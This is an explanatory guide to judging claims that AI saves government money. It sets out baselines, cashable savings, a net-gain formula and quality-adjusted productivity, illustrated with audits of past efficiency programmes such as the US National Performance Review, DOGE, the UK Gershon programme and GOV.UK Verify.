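# How to evaluate claims that AI makes government more efficient

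## What an efficiency claim about government asserts

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, read application forms, answer questions from the public and decide some cases, and they often justify the spending by saying that it saves money or staff time. In a widely repeated claim from June 2025, the UK government press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* stated that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, saved civil servants an average of 26 minutes a day. The government equated that saving across the 20,000 people in the trial with 1,130 extra years of staff time every year.

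Even if officials really save all 26 minutes, the public benefits only if they do something useful with the time or their department spends less on staff. The emails and reports must also be no worse than the ones officials would have written alone, and the gain must exceed the price of the licences and the cost of correcting the assistant's mistakes. The 26-minute figure is an average of what users themselves reported, and it doesn't show whether any of these conditions were met. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the study behind the press release, could not establish how staff spent the time.

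Such claims are older than AI. New Public Management, a wave of reforms that began in the 1980s, brought targets, agencies, contracting out and other business methods into government. Its supporters promised cheaper, better services. Digital government was the later effort to move forms, payments and records online and, in more ambitious versions, to redesign services around their users. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *Improving government's productivity through better cost information* (2025) that British departments converted the simple transactions first and left the complex, costly ones behind.

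### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An input is something an office uses, such as staff time, money or equipment. Output is what the office produces, such as decided claims, and an outcome is what changes for people as a result, such as a family becoming able to pay its rent. Efficiency, or productivity, is how much output of a given quality the office produces from a given amount of input.

*The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), the UK finance ministry HM Treasury's rules for how departments report savings, also requires outputs or outcomes to hold steady or rise before a change counts as an efficiency. A department that halves its staff and decides a third fewer claims has raised its output per head, but under these rules it has only cut spending. Efficiencies and other spending reductions can be of similar size. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance*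 (2026) gives a total of about £16 billion, made up of £9.2 billion of efficiencies and £7.2 billion of other reductions in planned spending, which may come from weaker demand, a change of policy or a decision to drop planned work.

Every claim of a gain compares work done with the system to work done without it. The comparison may use a baseline, which is the measured cost, speed and quality of the work before the system arrived, or a counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Say an office spent 40 minutes on each application last year and spends 30 minutes now that it has AI. If a shorter form would have cut the time to 34 minutes anyway, the AI saved four minutes, not the ten that a comparison with the baseline shows. The UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, *The Green Book*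 (2026), calls what would happen under current arrangements "business as usual" and requires officials to compare every shortlisted option with it.

A randomised controlled trial estimates the counterfactual by assigning people or cases to AI or no AI by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in that assignment. If staff volunteer for the tool instead, the comparison can suffer from selection bias, which is a difference in results caused by how the groups already differed rather than by the tool. For example, volunteers may be quicker with new software.

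### Cashable and non-cashable savings

A cashable saving lets a department cut a budget or spend the money elsewhere. If staff save time but still work the same paid hours, the saving is non-cashable. HM Treasury uses the terms "cash releasing" and "non-cash releasing", and gives the example of a new IT system that lets ten staff process 150 customer queries an hour instead of 100. If all ten stay and answer the additional queries, the saving is non-cashable. If only 100 queries arrive, seven people can handle them, and the department can save three salaries. Managers decide which kind of saving the system produces.

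Non-cashable savings can benefit the public greatly, since fifty more answers an hour may clear a queue. But they cannot offset a budget cut, and an office that plans its staffing as if they could will end up short of people.

The Treasury counts a saving as cashable only if it recurs in later years, is net of the cost of achieving it, and causes no unplanned costs elsewhere in central or local government. Delaying a project by six months doesn't qualify, because it only moves the spending into the next year. Cancelling a programme doesn't qualify either, because the original outcome is not delivered.

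Headline totals often mix the two kinds of benefit. The British government has estimated that digital technology could bring £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, about £36 billion of it from simplifying and automating work. A parliamentary question asked for the cashable part, a breakdown by department and the investment required. The department's reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), confirmed that the estimate covers both kinds of benefit but gave none of the three figures. It said the estimate was meant to highlight "the value at stake". The reply therefore doesn't show how much of the £45 billion a finance minister could spend.

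### Output without a price

A company that adopts AI can look at its sales to judge the effect, but most government offices have no comparable measure. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains that in a competitive market, the price of a product reflects both what it cost to make and what buyers expect to get from it. A decision on a benefit claim has no price, so someone has to value it by other means.

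One method of measuring government productivity sets the value of the output equal to the cost of the inputs. Output divided by input then always equals one, so measured productivity never changes. If AI halved the cost of deciding claims, the recorded value of the decisions would halve too, and the statistics would show no improvement.

The alternative is to count the output directly and apply a quality adjustment, which corrects for changes in accuracy, timeliness, fairness or results. The UK Statistics Authority gives the example of a factory that makes one good brick in one period and two broken bricks in the next. The count doubles, but the value of the output falls to nothing because nobody will pay for a broken brick. Similarly, two failed operations are not worth twice as much as one successful operation, and two wrong benefit decisions are not worth twice as much as one right decision.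 A count of cases closed per hour is therefore not enough to establish whether an AI system has made an office more efficient.

The choice of what to count can reverse the result. When Universal Credit replaced six British benefits, each claimant had one file instead of several. The UK Statistics Authority notes that counting files could have shown productivity falling by as much as 86%, although the reform was supposed to remove duplicate work. The Office for National Statistics abandoned that measure in 2018 and went back to valuing the output at its cost. If an AI system settled a claim in one contact instead of three, an office that counts contacts would likewise appear less productive.

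Weighting services by their cost, the usual substitute for prices, has a similar flaw because a move to a cheaper channel can appear as a loss of output. For hospital procedures, statisticians avoid this by giving the same operation equal weight with or without an overnight stay, when the patients are alike. A fair comparison of a chatbot with a telephone line would also need to weight the two equally, after first establishing that they give equally good answers.

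### The net-gain formula

What the public gains from a system over a given period, usually a year, is:

net gain = N × (c0 − c1) × r − I − Q − A

An invented benefits office can show what each term does.

- N is the number of cases. The office uses AI on 100,000 claims a year.
- c0 and c1 are the staff cost per case without and with AI. A claim would take £30 of staff time without the system and takes £24 with it, including the time staff spend checking its work, so the gross saving is £600,000.
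- r is the realisation share, the fraction of freed staff time that the office turns into more output, better output or lower spending. If half the time goes into deciding more claims and the rest dissolves into the working day, r is 0.5 and £300,000 is left.
- I is the cost of buying and running the system, including licences, training and maintenance. At £150,000, it takes half of what was left.
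- Q is the cost of lost quality, and is negative if quality improves. It includes any added administrative burden, meaning the time, money and stress that dealing with government costs the public: if vaguer letters keep claimants on the telephone for an extra 5,000 hours, worth £10 each, Q is £50,000.
- A is the added accountability cost, the cost of keeping decisions explainable, reviewable, open to appeal and correctable, including redress when they are wrong. One more appeals officer costs £40,000.

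The net gain is £60,000, a tenth of the gross saving. I, Q and A together come to £240,000, which is 40% of £600,000, so the office breaks even if it puts 40% of the freed time to use and loses money if it uses less. *The Green Book* calls this threshold a "switching value" and asks officials to calculate it for their key assumptions.

Public claims often stop after the first two steps. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) covers a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings for probation staff. Usage records show that staff used it for 1.2 million meetings in just under ten months. The ministry multiplies that count by ten minutes saved per meeting, a "broad operational assumption", to get about 200,000 hours. It labels the result illustrative and adds that it takes no account of the quality of the summaries. By mid-September 2026 the count had passed 1.5 million,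 according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The same assumption would now give 250,000 hours, without any new evidence of how much time the tool saves per meeting.

Departments frequently do not know c0. Central government spends about £450 billion a year on running costs, but the National Audit Office found that some departments cannot say what an individual service costs. Many divide a total budget by the number of transactions, which gives an average but hides where the work occurs. Closer study of Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, showed that its cost per transaction was high because caseworkers retyped information from online applications into several old systems. Anyone testing an AI tool needs to know about such a step, because the tool may or may not remove it. The civil service also has no standard policy on recording staff time, according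 to *Government services* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending. An office without such records could ask a sample of staff to keep a time diary for a couple of days before the system is introduced.

The realisation share is even harder to estimate. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that a few minutes here and there rarely add up to a usable block of time, and faster drafting does little for throughput if the draft then waits for approval. N can also be misleading, because the public's use of AI may lead to more submissions, some of them repetitive or of poor quality, as the same guide describes. These extra cases increase the apparent saving, since the office saves £6 on each, but they also increase its total workload.

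Two cautions apply to Q and A. Q should include only the change in quality that comes from the system itself, because r already includes any better work that staff do in their freed time. And some losses, such as unfair treatment of a small group, have no agreed price. *The Green Book* tells officials to weigh such effects alongside those they can express in money, which is more honest than entering a zero. It also tells them to raise cost estimates and lower benefit estimates, because appraisals have a proven tendency to be too optimistic.

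### Six uses of AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes in *AI in the public sector* (2024) that claims about AI in public services usually promise either efficiency or quality. Help with analysing documents is an efficiency gain, while a better tool for diagnosing cancer is a quality gain. In the formula, a promise of efficiency means that c1 is below c0, and a promise of quality means that Q is negative. A single system may improve one while worsening the other, and the balance depends a good deal on the system's purpose.

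| Use | Example | One "case" | Where a saving can leak away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Drafts an email or summarises a meeting | A document or meeting | Scattered minutes that nobody uses (r) |
| Document processing | Copies details from an application form into a case system | A form | Misread entries (Q) |
| Advice to caseworkers | Finds the rule that applies to a claimant | A query | Wrong advice that the official follows (Q) |
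| Public chatbot | Guides a jobseeker towards training | An enquiry | People who still have to telephone (Q) |
| Automated decision | Approves or refuses a claim | A decision | Explanations, appeals and redress (A) |
| Drafting of laws and rules | Produces a first draft of a regulation | A bill or regulation | Defects that surface once the rule is in force (Q and A) |

Ministers and vendors tend to call all six "AI", but a result for one is weak evidence about the others. An official who edits a machine's draft can catch a mistake before the draft is sent. When a system refuses a claim on its own, the first person who could notice a mistake is the claimant, who may not know the rules or may give up before appealing.

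## Savings that governments counted themselves, and what auditors found

Governments published savings totals for administrative reforms long before they bought AI, and auditors have since checked several of them. Officials usually counted the savings from their own government's reforms, as they did for the Copilot result that the British government announced.

### Budget forecasts and contract ceilings

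In March 1993 President Clinton announced a review, led by Vice President Al Gore, to make the US federal government "work better and cost less". The review became a lasting programme, the National Performance Review (NPR). Its first report projected savings of about $108 billion over five years if agencies carried out all its recommendations. The programme's own tally, *Savings Associated with NPR* (1999), gives a total of $136.6 billion after a second round of recommendations.

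The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, looked into the total that year. Its report, *NPR's Savings* (1999), explains that the figures came from the White House budget office. For each recommendation, budget office staff projected what an agency would have spent without the change, subtracted what they expected it to spend now, and called the difference a saving. They didn't go back to measure what agencies saved. They counted a 1993 projection for NASA as "achieved" in 1996. About $34.3 billion of the total was for 1999 and 2000, although the budget office had last updated its figures in 1997. A further $23.1 billion came from auctions of wireless licences, which raised revenue but didn't make any agency more productive.

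GAO examined six recommendations at three agencies. Together, the six recommendations accounted for $29.6 billion of the claimed savings. For four of them, with claimed savings of $21.8 billion, the budget office had kept no record of the calculation, and its staff could only reconstruct how they thought they had done it. GAO concluded that nobody could substantiate the savings. It had picked large claims rather than a random sample, so its findings don't extend to the rest of the total. It also did not calculate what the correct figure would have been.

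The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025, published better records. Its website listed cancelled contracts, grants and leases, and by October 2025 it put its total savings at $214 billion. For many contracts, it counted the full ceiling, the most an agency could have ordered, as savings. If an agency would have ordered $20 million of work under a contract with a $100 million ceiling, cancelling the contract saves at most $20 million.

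Journalists did most of the early checking. In February 2025 the New York Times found that the largest item on DOGE's list, an $8 billion immigration enforcement contract, was worth $8 million. In August Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings and put the real amount at about $1.4 billion. In December the New York Times found that the 13 largest entries were all wrong. The top two were defence contracts, with claimed savings of $7.9 billion, and both were still in force. DOGE's errors were found much faster than those of the 1990s because outsiders could compare each entry with federal contract records.

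### The Gershon programme

After a 2004 review by Sir Peter Gershon, the British government aimed to make efficiency gains of £21.5 billion a year by 2007-08 and to cut more than 70,000 civil service posts. Around two thirds of the gains were supposed to be cashable. Departments measured their own gains and the Treasury checked the figures. By September 2006, departments had reported gains of £13.3 billion.

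In 2007 the National Audit Office's *The Efficiency Programme* graded that sum:

| Share of the £13.3 billion | Amount | Auditors' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | £3.5 billion | Fairly represents efficiencies made |
| 51% | £6.7 billion | Represents efficiency, with measurement problems and uncertainties |
| 23% | £3.1 billion | May represent efficiency, but the measures do not yet show it or the figure may be substantially wrong |

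The Public Accounts Committee took this to mean that 74% of the gains were uncertain. The government answered, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Forty Eighth to the Fifty Fourth* (2007), that over 75% of them represented efficiency. Both statements fit the table, because the MPs grouped the middle row with the bottom one and the government grouped it with the top one. The MPs' reading is safer for setting budgets. An office may well have become more efficient, but nobody can tell how far its budget can fall without knowing the size of the gain.

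The grading had consequences. According to HM Treasury, by the end of 2007 all but one of the initiatives the auditors had examined either met the Treasury's measurement rules or had left the programme. By then, the total reported savings had passed £20 billion.

### Forecasts for online services

The British government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) estimated that moving central government's transactions online would save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year. These transactions, which included tax returns, driving tests and benefit claims, cost roughly £6 billion to £9 billion a year to administer. The upper figure was based on the records of 17 services that had already moved some users online. Analysts used these records to work out how much a service saves each time another 1% of its transactions moves online. The saving was about £320,000 a year for a service with over eight million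 transactions and £60,000 for one with under a million. They then assumed every service handling more than 10,000 transactions a year would reach 82% online use, because 82% of British adults were online.

A second calculation, based on departments' accounts, gave the lower figure. The two figures are close, but this is only limited confirmation because the second method took its cost ratios partly from the same case studies.

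The *Digital Efficiency Report* acknowledged that its headline figure excluded the investment needed, which it called "not trivial", and included savings that departments had already written into their plans. About £0.6 billion of the annual saving would go to people who pay fees for services, through lower prices, rather than to public budgets. That left some £1.1 billion to £1.2 billion a year for the government, before deducting the investment.

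Nobody seems to have tested the forecast directly. In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government claimed £3.56 billion of benefits from "digital and technology transformation" between April 2012 and March 2015. That is nearly three times what the 2012 forecast implied for those years, but it covers technology in general as well as online services. The auditors had also criticised how the Government Digital Service calculated its IT savings for 2013-14, as Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reports. Computer Weekly notes that the civil service had shrunk by 18% by the end of 2014, against a planned 23% by 2015, but general budget cuts in those years make it hard to tell how much of the reduction came from digital services.

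GOV.UK Verify, a single way for people to prove their identity to any online government service, is easier to judge because its business case set targets. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compares them with the results:

| | Target or forecast | Position in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
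| People who succeed in signing up at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016-17 to 2019-20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

Even the reduced estimate is doubtful. The Government Digital Service classed all the savings as non-cash-releasing, and Computer Weekly reports that £148 million of the total was money departments had supposedly avoided spending on their own identity systems. They avoided that spending only if they would otherwise have built such systems, and at least 11 of the 19 connected services could already be reached through another online system. The National Audit Office could not reproduce the estimate from the evidence it received. By September 2018, Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million.

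Verify's software worked. Government reviewers called it "an innovative technical success" in 2017, but warned that the benefits depended on many people signing up. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) attributes the failure to the work around the software, because Verify did not resolve how departments handled identity from start to finish. Departments still had to match each verified person to the right entry in their own records. An AI system can likewise meet its specification and save nothing if few people use it or the next step in the office's process is as slow as before.

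### Twenty years of shared back offices

Since 2004 British governments have tried to save money by having departments share payroll, personnel, finance and procurement services. According to Personnel Today's *MPs slam Whitehall's 'flimsy' plans for shared services*, MPs dismissed an early forecast of £1.4 billion a year in savings as "flimsy" because the government didn't know what these functions cost. Johnstone (2012), in *Shared services centres undershoot savings*, reported that five shared centres had cost £1.4 billion to build and run, about £500 million more than planned. Officials had expected them to save £159 million by 2010-11. A later scheme with two centres saved £90 million but cost £94 million, according to Public Finance's *Leadership and governance failures jeopardise shared services scheme, PAC finds* (2016).

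The current strategy groups departments into five clusters, each with a common system. The Cabinet Office, which leads the strategy, never wrote a full business case for it, arguing that a strategy is neither a programme nor a project. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) puts the expected benefits over the strategy's lifetime at £1.0 billion after costs. The Treasury has committed £1.15 billion to the strategy since 2021.

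Two months after that audit, Jerome Glass, the official in charge of the strategy, told MPs that its potential benefits were "over £4 billion", against about £900 million of recent funding (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The underlying estimate was £4.3 billion over 15 years. Computer Weekly's *PAC worried shared services strategy set to fail* (2026) reports that by the time the committee published its findings in July, the Cabinet Office had acknowledged that it could not say what the total costs would be and that the £4.3 billion took no account of them. In a follow-up letter, the Cabinet Office put the cost of the change at £846 million in one place and around £1.6 billion in another, and compared these figures with the £4 billion that departments might have spent on buying systems separately. MPs objected that the costs and benefits didn't start from the same baseline,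 and that the costs left out two of the five clusters.

The Treasury, which funds the strategy, has not yet agreed to join its own cluster, and neither has the Department for Education, although the cluster's business case assumes that both will take part. The committee wanted an urgent review. Beyond the Vote's *Government shared services* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that ministers should seriously consider abandoning the project if they cannot give assurances.

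### How the totals went wrong

Some totals grew because officials chose a convenient baseline. The Gershon job cuts were supposed to count from 1 April 2004, but the Treasury allowed five departments to start earlier, so 3,205 of the reported reductions, or 7%, had happened before the programme began. The Treasury replied that a uniform date would have penalised departments for making early progress. That may justify crediting those departments, but the programme can't have caused cuts made before it began. In other cases, there was no baseline at all. In *Digital transformation in government* (2023), the Public Accounts Committee urged departments to include basic facts in their business cases, such as what a service costs now and how many staff run it. In December 2025, the committee found that departments were still not required to cost individual services in that detail.

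In nearly every programme, governments presented gross savings as net ones. The £4.3 billion for shared services is the largest British example, but a smaller American one shows more clearly how this happens. The National Performance Review recommended reorganising the Department of Agriculture, and the White House budget office estimated that the resulting job cuts would save $770 million. Congress's budget office estimated $446 million. They differed mainly over severance pay and relocation, which the White House assumed the department could absorb. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions moved benefit claimants to cheaper payment methods and counted the saving, but did not subtract the £164 million it spent in 2005-06 on a new type of Post Office account. The government said the account had a separate business case. It also argued that tracing every past cost would be inefficient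 and might discourage departments from making valid gains. The Treasury rejects that argument in its present rules on cashable savings.

The White House also counted the same $770 million twice, once as a saving from reorganising the department and again as part of a government-wide plan to cut staff. GAO found a possible second case at NASA, worth up to $1.4 billion, where recommendations from 1993 and 1995 covered some of the same changes. White House officials said, correctly, that the Agriculture overlap was under 1% of the total, but admitted that they had no mechanism to prevent others. DOGE at first listed one $655 million foreign aid contract three times. A department would make this mistake with AI if it counted both the hours an AI assistant saves and the posts it cut because of those hours.

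Some savings were partly costs moved to another budget. When claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, failed to prove their identity through Verify, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions had to check them by hand, at an expected cost of £40 million according to Tech Monitor. The Government Digital Service's cost figure also left out what departments spent on adapting their systems. Other costs moved from departments to the Digital Service, which paid identity companies more than £20 for each new verification. Apart from the tax authority, no department paid its invoices for using Verify between 2016-17 and 2018-19, so the system looked free to them. The public also lost time, since only 38% of Universal Credit claimants could verify themselves online.

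The largest sums in the American audit were for savings that would probably have come anyway. The White House credited the National Performance Review with the entire expected fall in NASA's budget from 1996 to 2000, $8.5 billion, although Congress had capped spending and NASA's administrator had begun cutting costs before the review existed. It also credited the review with $7.0 billion in cuts to nuclear weapons spending, but the Cold War had ended and the recommendation was for the Department of Energy to "continue" cuts already under way. These two items make up more than half of the $29.6 billion that GAO examined. Likewise, if an office introduces an AI assistant during a hiring freeze, its payroll will fall whether or not the assistant works.

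Quality checks were weak even where the rules required them. Under Gershon, the Department of Health counted shorter hospital stays as an efficiency while more patients were being readmitted. The government answered that readmissions had been rising for at least three years before the programme, that patients were living longer with chronic illness, and that death rates and patient satisfaction had improved. The earlier trend weakens the accusation but doesn't settle it, because shorter stays could have made readmissions rise faster than they otherwise would have. Someone needed to estimate that difference before the department counted the saving, but the department was still researching the cause when the government replied.

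### Savings that held up

Mistakes sometimes made a total too small. The White House left $1.9 billion of later savings out of its estimate for the Department of Agriculture, more than twice the $770 million it claimed. Carelessness explains that omission better than a wish to impress, which suggests that a badly counted total could be too low or too high.

Defenders of these programmes also argue that targets change behaviour even when the savings are badly calculated, and they have some evidence. GAO's *Reinventing Government* reports that when GAO asked ten agencies in 2000 about 72 of the National Performance Review's recommendations, the agencies described 33 as fully implemented and another 30 as partly implemented. The agencies were assessing their own progress, and GAO repeated that it could not separate the programme's effects from those of other reforms. In Britain, even the MPs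 who doubted the Gershon figures agreed that the programme had made departments pay more attention to efficiency. Glass made a similar case for shared services in 2026, arguing that three centres were already running, two clusters were producing benefits, and departments would need the new systems to use AI well. These are reasonable arguments for continuing a reform, but they don't justify including a particular sum in a budget.

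GAO found only one of its six American cases straightforward. Congress had phased out a subsidy for wool and mohair by 1996, which avoided a projected $702 million in payments to farmers over six years. This saved real money, but by the Treasury's definition it was a spending cut, not an efficiency.

The British auditors' best example, the £1.2 billion a year that the Department of Health saved by buying medicines more cheaply, was an efficiency in the full sense. The National Audit Office also found the count of Gershon job cuts, 45,551 by the time of its review, "broadly robust" despite the argument over starting dates. But a headcount doesn't show whether the remaining staff do as much work as before.

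The evidence on driving test bookings is more complete, although the figures are the government's own. The agency responsible began taking bookings online in 2003. By 2012, more than three quarters of its nearly two million bookings a year were online, one of its two call centres had closed, and the staff working on bookings had fallen from 400 to 75. The *Digital Efficiency Report* doesn't compare these savings with the cost of building the service, but an auditor could count the bookings and staff and confirm that the call centre had closed.

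## Long-run records of cost and quality after earlier reforms

A savings audit covers one programme, and the money saved there may be spent elsewhere in government. A few researchers have instead followed whole governments over decades. The reforms they studied relied heavily on computers, and officials promised much the same from them as they now do from AI. In the mid-1980s Britain's Inland Revenue, which collected direct taxes, predicted that a new system for taxing wages would bring "large savings in our administrative costs".

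### Thirty years of British running costs

In *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?*, Hood and Dixon (2015) tested whether reforms had delivered on the promise in the title, using UK central government from 1980 onward. They chose Britain because it was an early and eager adopter of New Public Management, a movement Hood had helped to name.

They measured cost mainly by running costs, which are what government spends on employing civil servants and running its offices, excluding benefits, grants and contracts. They tracked these costs for all civil departments together and for the tax-collecting departments separately. An earlier article, Hood and Dixon's *A Model of Cost-Cutting in Government?* (2013), also used the civil service paybill. To measure quality, they counted formal complaints and legal challenges to government decisions. These reflect whether people think officials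 apply the rules carefully and treat like cases alike, and they stay fairly comparable as administrative technology changes.

The definition of running costs changed over time, so the totals are not comparable. Hood and Dixon explain in *UK government running costs* that a change in 2004 took many prison, court and immigration staff out of the figures. In 2011 the Treasury added quangos, public bodies that sit outside departments, which raised the reported cost for 2008-09 from £16 billion to £22 billion. The Treasury then took out many staff of the tax and benefits departments, and the figure for 2012-13 was about £13 billion. Anyone who read these totals as a series would have seen a steep rise and a steeper fall, but could not have told how much of either reflected a real change in costs.

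Where the official documents gave figures on both the old and the new definition for the same period, Hood and Dixon used the overlap to convert later figures back to the earlier format. Where there was no overlap they couldn't do this, so they compared several imperfect sources and put more trust in conclusions on which the sources agreed. Hood and Dixon summarise the results for the three decades to 2010:

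| Series | Change over the three decades |
|---|---|
| Running costs of civil departments, after inflation | Up by about two fifths |
| Number of civil servants | Down by about a third |
| Civil service paybill, after inflation | Roughly unchanged |
| Complaints to ombudsmen | Up steeply, especially in the 1990s |
| Legal challenges | Roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s; afterwards immigration cases kept climbing and the rest were fairly stable |

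The rise in running costs came from items other than pay, such as consultancy and IT. Staff numbers fell by a third while the paybill stayed flat, so the average cost per official must have risen by about half. A department that replaces clerks with software and consultants can report a much smaller workforce and still spend more. The tax departments, where one might have expected computers and tighter management to help most, also cost substantially more to run in real terms.

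The evidence on quality is less clear. The increase in complaints and legal cases is much smaller, though it doesn't disappear, if one counts only the complaints that ombudsmen upheld and the cases that passed the first stage. The evidence also didn't support some common criticisms of the reforms. Pemberton (2017), reviewing the book in *The New Public Management*, notes that Hood and Dixon found no support for the claim that the drafting of laws had deteriorated.

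Hood and Dixon conclude that, at best, government cost about the same as before and worked about as well, and at worst, it cost substantially more and worked decidedly worse. Even the best case falls short of the cheaper and better government that reformers had promised.

### Did the reforms cause the rise?

Nobody knows what British government would have cost without New Public Management. The reforms also came at the same time as new computer systems and new methods of political communication, so their effects are hard to separate.

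Government was also doing more. Dixon and Hood acknowledge that defenders of the civil service could call a stable paybill a success, because public spending more than doubled. Pemberton attributes part of the rise in running costs to the growth of benefit payments from the mid-1990s, but the timing fits poorly. According to Civil Service World's *Coalition cuts unprecedented* (2012), an earlier analysis by Hood and Dixon found that running costs rose by 47% in real terms between 1980-81 and 1992-93. If those figures are comparable with the later ones, the whole net increase in running costs came before benefit payments grew.

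Administration costs in English local government followed a similar path to those in central government, although councils are often said to have a very different culture. Hood and Dixon also found little difference for Scottish departments and for executive agencies, the semi-independent units that were meant to benefit most from focused management. These similarities make it less likely that something peculiar to Whitehall pushed costs up, and they give no sign that the reforms held costs down. But the comparisons are weak, because councils and agencies were being reformed in the same years.

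Complaints may have other causes. People may have become more willing to complain or better informed about how to, and the number of immigration cases depends on how many people apply and on the law. Hood and Dixon suggest that departments with a third fewer staff had less capacity for complex cases. That is plausible, but their data can't separate it from the other explanations.

Later figures show that government can cut its paybill. Civil service salaries cost £11.13 billion in 2014, £2.49 billion less in real terms than in 2010, mainly because there were 18% fewer staff. The official series for administration costs shows a larger fall, of 27% between 2011-12 and 2014-15, but it is much harder to interpret because reclassification affected some departments more than others. The four departments with the largest administration costs averaged a 32% reduction, while departments less affected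 by reclassification averaged 11%.

Hood and Dixon propose that officials calculate a figure in both the old and the new way whenever they change its definition. Dixon, Travers and Hood (2015), in *The evidence paradox*, report objections from officials and others at a seminar: changes are too frequent for this to be practical, and staff may game a measure that never changes. The risk of gaming is a good reason to change a measure, but not to skip calculating it both ways when it changes. An office that redefines a "case" when it installs an AI system could count cases both ways for a year, because otherwise nobody will be able to compare its work before and after.

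### European studies of New Public Management

For *Searching for Impacts in Performance-Oriented Management Reform*, Pollitt and Dan worked with partners at ten other universities to collect 519 studies of New Public Management reforms in 26 European countries and the European Commission. They recorded whether each study found a change in processes, outputs or outcomes. Most studies looked only at changes in processes, such as a new way of appraising staff. Just 45, under 9%, examined outcomes.

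Processes improved in 58% of the cases where researchers looked at them, outputs in 53% and outcomes in 44%. Most of the others showed no change, but around a fifth in each group got worse. The results were least favourable for outcomes, which matter most to the public, and researchers looked at outcomes in far fewer cases.

Two of the studies illustrate that a better process does not guarantee better outcomes. In French central government, management tools clearly improved internal procedures but had no effect on outcomes, and staff morale fell. In Danish schools, average exam scores barely changed after performance reforms and quality improved slightly, but inequality between pupils grew. The number of officials who use an AI assistant and the speed at which it produces a draft are likewise evidence about process, and do not show whether outcomes improved.

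These percentages are not the odds that a reform will work. Pollitt and Dan included almost any kind of study, so a single case counts as much as a national programme, and a tiny improvement as much as a large one. Many of the studies did not establish that the reform caused the change, and some of the writers were consultants, officials or politicians, who may have wanted to promote the reform.

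Pollitt and Dan list conditions that helped or hindered New Public Management, including staff skills, corruption, the local organisational culture and sudden changes of government. They don't conclude that it failed. A later review by Lapuente and Van de Walle also found that success depended on the administrative setting, according to a summary by ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand. A good result from an AI tool in one well-run office is therefore limited evidence of what the same tool would do in another office.

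### Contracting out

When a government contracts out a service, it pays a private firm to deliver it. Researchers have often compared the cost of doing this with the cost of public delivery. Petersen, Hjelmar and Vrangbæk (2015) describe the main earlier reviews in *Is Contracting Out Still the Great Panacea?*. In 1997, Domberger and Jensen concluded that contracting out could save around 20% with a similar level of service. In reviews published in 1998 and 2000, Graeme Hodge found savings of 6% to 12% after including transaction costs (writing contracts, evaluating bids and monitoring the firm).

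For a service that costs £1 million a year, Domberger and Jensen's estimate implies a saving of £200,000, and Hodge's implies £60,000 to £120,000. The reviews cover different studies, so transaction costs may not explain the whole difference. Boyne examined almost 40 British and American studies in 1998 and also found savings, but criticised many of the studies for measuring quality badly.

Petersen and colleagues' review, *Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea?* (2018), covers 49 studies published between 2000 and 2014. In these studies, the savings from contracting out became smaller over time. They were much larger in technical services than in social services, and twice as large in English-speaking countries as elsewhere.

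Results varied widely around the averages. Among the 43 studies in the 2015 version, one of Irish waste collection found a 45% saving, while one of American health services found that costs rose by 17% and quality fell. Few of the studies measured quality thoroughly, and many left out transaction costs. The same gap appears in Petersen and Hjelmar's *Marketization of welfare services in Scandinavia*, a review of childcare, care for the elderly and other services in Denmark and Sweden. In terms of the net-gain formula, researchers usually measured the gross saving but not Q, and they often measured only part of I.

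The difference between technical and social services probably matters for AI. A town can specify how often a firm must empty the bins and check that it does, but good care for an elderly person is much harder to specify. Copying details from a form is more like emptying bins, and advising a family on its benefits is more like providing care. If governments automate the easily checked tasks first, as they tended to contract out easily checked services first, the early savings will overstate what later automation saves.

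Petersen and colleagues also describe how a firm may bid low to win a first contract, then raise its price once competitors have left the market. An office that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier's AI system could face a similar price rise, so a first-year licence price is a poor basis for a ten-year cost estimate.

### How statisticians measure productivity

Running costs can rise because an office is wasteful or because it does more work, and only a measure of output can distinguish the two. But Dunleavy and Carrera point out in *Growing the productivity of government services* that national statisticians long valued government output at its cost, and so in effect assumed that productivity never changed.

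In Britain the Atkinson Review, which the economist Tony Atkinson led for the national statistical office, set out in 2005 how to measure output directly. Statisticians count the activities of a service and weight each kind by what it cost in a base year, so that a heart operation counts for more than a blood test:

change in output = (base-year unit costs × new quantities) ÷ (base-year unit costs × old quantities)

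They then divide the result by the change in inputs, adjusted for inflation. The review also recommended adjusting output for quality. This matters because, according to slides from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2013), a sudden rise in measured productivity often comes from overloading staff or quietly lowering quality. The slides also describe the adjustment as very hard to do well.

Suppose a licensing office spent £10 on each renewal and £50 on each new application last year. It decided 10,000 renewals and 8,000 new applications, for a total of £500,000. This year it uses AI for renewals and decides 14,000 of them. It decides the same number of new applications, and its total cost, including the AI, is unchanged after inflation. But the share of correct decisions across all its work has fallen from 95% to 90%.

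| Method | Measured change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Value output at its cost | 0% |
| Count decisions | +22% |
| Weight decisions by cost | +8% |
| Weight by cost, and give wrong decisions no value | +2.3% |
| Weight by cost, and let each wrong decision cancel a right one | −4% |

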